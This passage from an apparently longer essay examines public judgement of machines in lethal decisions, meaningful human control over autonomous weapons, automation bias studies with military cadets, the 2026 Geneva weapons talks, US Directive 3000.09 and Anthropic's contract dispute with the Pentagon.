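Just mentioning the engineers made people less willing to sacrifice the one miner. The effect is modest, and some of the differences are only borderline statistically significant. Chen and Xie suggest that people expect more of programmers because they have time to think. If so, the public may judge the people who wrote a rule for shooting down airliners more harshly than a minister who had ten minutes to decide. The results also suggest that a government could make a weapon that follows such a rule more acceptable by talking about what "the system" does and never mentioning who programmed it.

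According to *How Humans Judge Machines*, which draws on dozens of experiments in the United States, people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. People would therefore probably give a minister who shot down a harmless airliner some credit for trying to save the people in the tower, but give a machine very little.

People don't judge machines only by how many people they save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, on whom to rescue after an accident. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused the accident.

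### Whether people want machines to decide at all

People can object to a machine making a decision even if they would not blame it afterwards. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found this objection in nine studies about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In one, a drone spots a man in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either a colonel or a computer decides to fire, and the missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. On a five-point scale of how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make such a decision, the colonel averaged 2.97 and the computer 1.69.

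In their next study, Bigman and Gray tested whether people objected to the computer because they expected it to make worse decisions. They told some participants that the missile had killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few civilians. This raised the ratings of both the colonel and the computer, but the gap between them remained. People also thought the computer was less able than the colonel to think and, especially, to feel, which Bigman and Gray argue partly explains the aversion. But giving a medical computer an emotional voice did not make people more willing to let it decide.

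People minded much less if the machine only advised. Of 100 people who read about a risky operation on a child, four wanted a computer to decide, 32 wanted a doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted a doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. Evidence of skill could also change people's minds. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer, but 72 per cent chose it when its rate was 95 per cent. The higher rate made no significant difference to people who read about only the doctor or only the computer, so the direct comparison seems to have persuaded those who read about both, and nobody can offer such a comparison for hijacked airliners.

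Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five members of the European Union, including Germany. Participants rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system had the least support in every country. Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. (The midpoint of that scale is 4, though the article also gives it as 3.5.)

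The best predictor of support was the belief that AI is good for society. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly affected people's overall support for military AI, but it made them less likely to accept the autonomous system. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear what other countries will do with it.

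The autonomous system in the survey fires at enemy units on a battlefield, and the question does not mention civilians. Someone could easily accept that system and still reject a machine that shoots down airliners. The survey also took place in January 2026, before the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab.

### Being blamed and being responsible

These findings cannot settle who is responsible. Most people could blame an AI for bombing prisoners even if it could not have understood what it was doing, and a minister who approved a reckless rule may be responsible even if nobody blames them. Kneer and Christen agree, and think it makes no sense to hold an autonomous system morally responsible, although their participants did.

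The findings can, however, test factual claims that philosophers make in their arguments. The philosopher John Danaher predicted in 2016 that robots would create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a death although nobody deserves it. The results from the three countries support the prediction that people would want to punish someone, since they assigned about as much responsibility in total when the pilot was an AI as when the pilot was human. Surveys cannot settle whether anyone deserves punishment, which is what Sparrow and his critics dispute.

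Danaher worries that people will then find a scapegoat. After the harmless airliner is shot down, the most likely one is the duty officer, because she is easy to identify and was present when the missile was launched. A ministry could also encourage the public to blame the software, and Kneer and Christen's results suggest that many people would do so. Blaming either the officer or the software would be a mistake that protects the people who approved the rule.

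How people assign blame can also affect what officials do. Official disobedience depends on a fair judgement afterwards. If people tend to blame a pilot for cancelling a strike that superiors wanted, a pilot who sees a child on the screen has a selfish reason to launch. A court that knew about this tendency could better guard against it, but would still have to decide whether the pilot was right.

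In all these experiments, participants learned in a few sentences who had decided and what had happened. An investigator looking into the deaths of 150 passengers would have to work this out from the test reports, the records of the meeting that approved the rule, and the names of the ministers who later left it in force.

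## What human control requires when there are only minutes

The investigator's work would be simpler if one person had clearly controlled the weapon. Campaigners, diplomats and the Pentagon all want people to keep some control over weapons but disagree about what those people have to do. Ten minutes still gives a minister time to make a decision, but an officer with ten seconds can do little more than watch.

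### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can control an automated weapon in three main ways. Someone "in the loop" approves each shot. Someone "on the loop" watches a weapon that fires by itself and can stop it. People can also set limits beforehand, such as where the weapon may fire, at what kind of object and for how long, and then leave it alone. People usually call this "out of the loop", which is misleading because somebody chose the limits.

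The arrangements differ most when communications fail or the person hesitates:

| What the person does | What the weapon does if it hears nothing |
|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Holds fire |
| Watches and can stop it | Fires |
| Sets limits beforehand | Fires if the target is within the limits |

If the telephone line fails while a harmless airliner is approaching, a weapon that needs human approval will not fire, but one that fires unless a human stops it will kill the 150 people aboard. On 11 September 2001, the authorisation to shoot did not reach the pilots. If the weapon had been one that fires unless stopped, an order to hold fire could have failed to get through in the same way.

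Suppose the alert reaches the minister with ten minutes left. A briefing takes two minutes, and the order and the missile need another two. That leaves six minutes for a hurried but real decision, enough to ask whether anyone has seen into the cockpit, what else could explain the radio silence and who lives under the flight path. A minister who can only stop the weapon has the same six minutes, but has to spend them looking for a reason not to fire. If killing the passengers requires near-certainty, the weapon should hold fire when the minister is in doubt, so the minister should be in the loop.

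### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" over weapons in the early 2010s, without settling what would make it meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of free action by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds, roughly, that people control what they do if they act from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. For a system made up of people and machines, they proposed two conditions:

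1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. If a minister approves a shot after seeing only the words "suspected renegade", a human is in the loop, but the system would have fired whatever else was true of the plane.

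A system can also meet one condition and fail the other. A battery that applies a rule about silence, course and distance satisfies tracing if members of parliament understood the rule thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it. But it fails tracking, because it will ignore anything the rule leaves out, such as a text message from a passenger who has retaken the cockpit. A language model that judges for itself might take account of the message, but it fails tracing if nobody understands how it reaches its conclusions.

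In the airliner case, a minister in the loop could satisfy both conditions, but only with preparation. Someone has to pass on the text message and anything else that might change the decision. The minister also has to understand the software well enough to know, for example, that a single electrical failure can produce two of its warning signs. Tracing requires one person who can both understand the software and answer for the decision, and these roles are usually split between engineers and ministers. A defence minister could learn about the software in regular exercises, but a cabinet colleague standing in that day probably would not have this knowledge.

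Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. A system that responds perfectly to a minister who simply counts lives will shoot down the airliner, and the German Federal Constitutional Court would still call that a violation of dignity. Meaningful control lets someone decide well and answer for the decision, but that decision can still be wrong.

### An incoming missile

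Suppose a warship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it arrives in 67 seconds, and at 900 metres a second, in 22. If several arrive together, no officer can judge each one. The captain therefore sets limits beforehand and switches the ship's guns to automatic, while an officer watches.

This can satisfy both conditions. Few reasons bear on whether to shoot at a missile, and a rule about speed, height and course can cover most of them. The captain has trained on the system, chose when to switch it on and answers for the result. The argument for accepting it is roughly this:

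1. The defence works only if it fires within seconds.
2. Nobody can judge each target in that time.
3. The target has nobody aboard, so destroying it kills no innocent person.
4. So people may let the machine fire within limits they have set.

Changing one premise at a time helps to show how much each matters. Suppose the missile is ten minutes away, so the second premise, that nobody has time to judge, is false. An officer might as well decide, but little would be lost if the machine did. Now suppose the target is an airliner with 150 people aboard. It turned towards the city just after take-off and is 40 seconds from a tower, so nobody has time to judge. The lack of time explains why no minister can approve the shot, but it does not make the shot permissible, because the weapon can still hold fire. So a machine may fire at the missile mainly because nobody is aboard, and the shortage of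 time is the reason to use a machine.

But the machine only estimates that nobody is aboard. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 30 sailors on average, and that an object the system classes as a missile is really a friendly jet, with two people in it, with probability *q*. Firing prevents 30(1 − *q*) expected deaths and causes 2*q*. With a threshold weight, *k*, of 5, the captain may fire if

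30(1 − *q*) > 5 × 2*q*,

so *q* must be below 0.75. If the object might instead be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the right-hand side becomes 750*q*, and *q* must be below about 0.04. The same gun with the same software can therefore be acceptable in the open ocean and unacceptable near an airport. Accepting automatic modes for missiles makes sense only if the people who set the limits know what else is in the sky, and Patriot crews in 2003 did not know enough.

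### Automation bias

The case for keeping a minister in the loop assumes that the minister assesses the plane independently instead of just agreeing with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can undermine that assumption. People may follow advice that other evidence contradicts, or miss a danger because the machine did not flag it.

The bias is hard to train away because it comes partly from sensible experience. An operator whose system has been right 500 times learns that checking is a waste of time. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and others in which people using highly reliable automation detected few of its failures. It also cites a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira and others, which found that when a usually reliable system made a mistake, people did worse if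 it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information.

Human approval removes errors only to the extent that the human judges independently. Suppose the software wrongly flags two of every 100 harmless silent planes as renegades. If the minister judges each flagged plane independently and wrongly agrees one time in ten, the air force shoots down 0.2 planes per 100. If the minister follows the software nine times in ten, the figure rises to 1.8. Approval then removes only a tenth of the errors, even though the minister looks just as much in control from outside.

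### What advice does to cadets

Salatino and colleagues built a game to study this in a moral setting, with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy as players. The cadets played drone operators looking at a radar display of 2,500 cells. A hundred grey cells each stood for ten allies, and in two-thirds of the rounds one white cell stood for an enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies died. Attacking killed the enemy but could also kill allies who were too close. In some rounds the cadets had no help, in others the computer described the situation, and in others it recommended what to do. This first experiment was mainly a test of the game.

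In the group's later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without help, with an aggressive AI adviser, and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult rounds, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

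Strikingly, the conservative AI had this effect too. Even if a government made its AI adviser cautious for safety, the minister could still feel only partly responsible for the decision. The minister would be just as responsible as before, but might ask fewer questions. The cadets were still engaged, however. The study also measured indirectly how much they felt they were causing the outcome, and this feeling was stronger in the morally difficult rounds.

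*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who practised command and control for three months with an adviser that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet considered an imaginary war and chose one of five options, which ranged between sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians and doing the reverse. The option with the fewest deaths overall also killed the most civilians.

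The cadets answered three times: first without advice, then after written advice to minimise total deaths, and finally after the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. After the first advice, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same for cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and by the human (10 of 21). Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the advice was reversed, and 16 returned to their original answer. About a third of all cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had begun, and only one finished less so.

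Several cadets distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the cadets as a group followed its advice about as often as a person's, so distrust of machines in general may do little to stop people from following a particular machine's advice.

These numbers probably overstate the influence of advice. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Everyone also heard the two recommendations in the same order. The advice also contained an argument, so a cadet who considered total deaths only after hearing it was arguably judging better, not merely deferring. At each stage, cadets said in effect that they were just following the adviser in no more than 8 per cent of the written explanations.

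Even so, the study suggests how a program could influence a minister without giving false information. "Firing minimises expected deaths" and "firing kills 150 people who have done nothing wrong" can both be true of the airliner, and if the minister reads only one of them, the decision may depend on which. *Robots in the moral loop* recommends that advisers present competing values together, which would take the minister a few extra seconds. The minister could also write down a provisional decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. Replacing the software with a human aide would not remove the influence, but aides differ from one another, whereas one program could give every minister the same slant for years.

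### People who refuse

People do sometimes overrule a machine. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet missile warning of 1983 even though the system rated it as highly reliable. He had an engineer's knowledge of the system and distrusted it because it was new. Ground radar had not confirmed any missiles either.

Petrov's situation favoured good judgement. He had evidence that did not come from the satellites, he understood how they could fail, and he had a few minutes to think. His job was to report, not to launch, so his superiors could still have checked a warning if he had passed it on. If the system had been set to retaliate unless he stopped it, being half sure that the warning was false might not have been enough. Years later he said that his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the safeguard depended on which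 person held the post.

Human chains of command also fail for reasons other than automation, as they did on 11 September 2001 and aboard the *Vincennes*. It would therefore be unfair to compare a biased minister who has software with an ideal minister who does not. The software may still be worth having if it corrects more mistakes than the minister's trust in it causes. That is most likely when it supplies facts the minister can check, such as the plane's climb rate, and least likely when it supplies only a verdict.

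### What the 2026 conference decided

No treaty sets how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate one. The decision required all 128 to agree.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort to start negotiations on a binding protocol. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules.

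*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from about two o'clock on Saturday morning that told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules that would preserve meaningful human control.

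Russia is right that existing law applies to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. But it is unclear whether the law requires a person to make these judgements about each attack. Because the conference changed nothing, a warship may still fire automatically at missiles. In the strike case, the wartime legal test is whether the child's death would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a state could argue that a machine may apply it. The conference did not cover the peacetime airliner case, so national law and the Chicago Convention still govern it.

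The proposed bans would change more. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). He would also prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, which is close to the tracing condition. His ban would allow a gun that shoots at missiles but not a machine that launched the strike on the terrorists. It would probably also prohibit a machine that shot down the airliner, since it would aim at an aircraft but kill the people inside. The Red Cross proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out shooting at the airliner too. Neither proposal would prevent a minister from approving a machine's recommendation without thinking about it.

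### The American directive

No US law requires a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls the supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* (2025). The main policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary, so the phrase can cover a minister who approves one shot or a captain who switches on a gun.

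The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the armed forces receive them. A major change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request an operator's input. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires Congress to be notified of any waiver within 30 days.

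The senior review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. This exemption clearly covers the incoming missile. The airliner also fits uncomfortably well, because a plane is equipment, a government building can be an installation with people inside, and ten minutes is not long. Whoever drafted the exemption surely had rockets in mind rather than passenger planes, and it would be safer for the text to exclude passenger planes explicitly. Even if the exemption does not cover them, an air force could still submit an anti-airliner weapon for senior review, since the directive does not ban one outright.

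In the strike case, the directive would allow a person to choose the target and send a guided missile, and senior officials could approve a machine that did both. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. A program that only picks out the terrorists' car for an officer could therefore be used without the weapons review, although automation bias is most likely to matter with that kind of program.

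These rules may be changing. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) objected to any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the president's memorandum keeps commanders "personally accountable". But accountability is only half of the tracing condition, and less testing would leave commanders answering for weapons they understood less well. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would write human judgement into law, though its text does not explain what that judgement would involve.

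### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A supplier can also try to limit what a military does with its software. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then took coercive measures against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The measures included designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued, calling the designation retaliation.

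The Pentagon can reasonably say that elected governments should decide how to defend a country, and that a supplier should not be able to use its terms to switch off a weapon during a war. Anthropic's position, that a company need not sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, is also reasonable. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes the dispute harder to settle.

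Anthropic's terms would let a model estimate for the minister how likely the airliner was to be a renegade, or help an officer find the terrorists, but would not let it fire in either case. They would also keep it out of an automatic missile defence if that counted as fully autonomous, even though such defences are widely accepted. Under "any lawful use", the permitted uses would depend on each country's law. A model could run the missile defence wherever such systems are legal. Germany could use it against drones but not to shoot down the airliner, and in the United States the 2023 directive would leave much of the decision to the officials who review the weapon.
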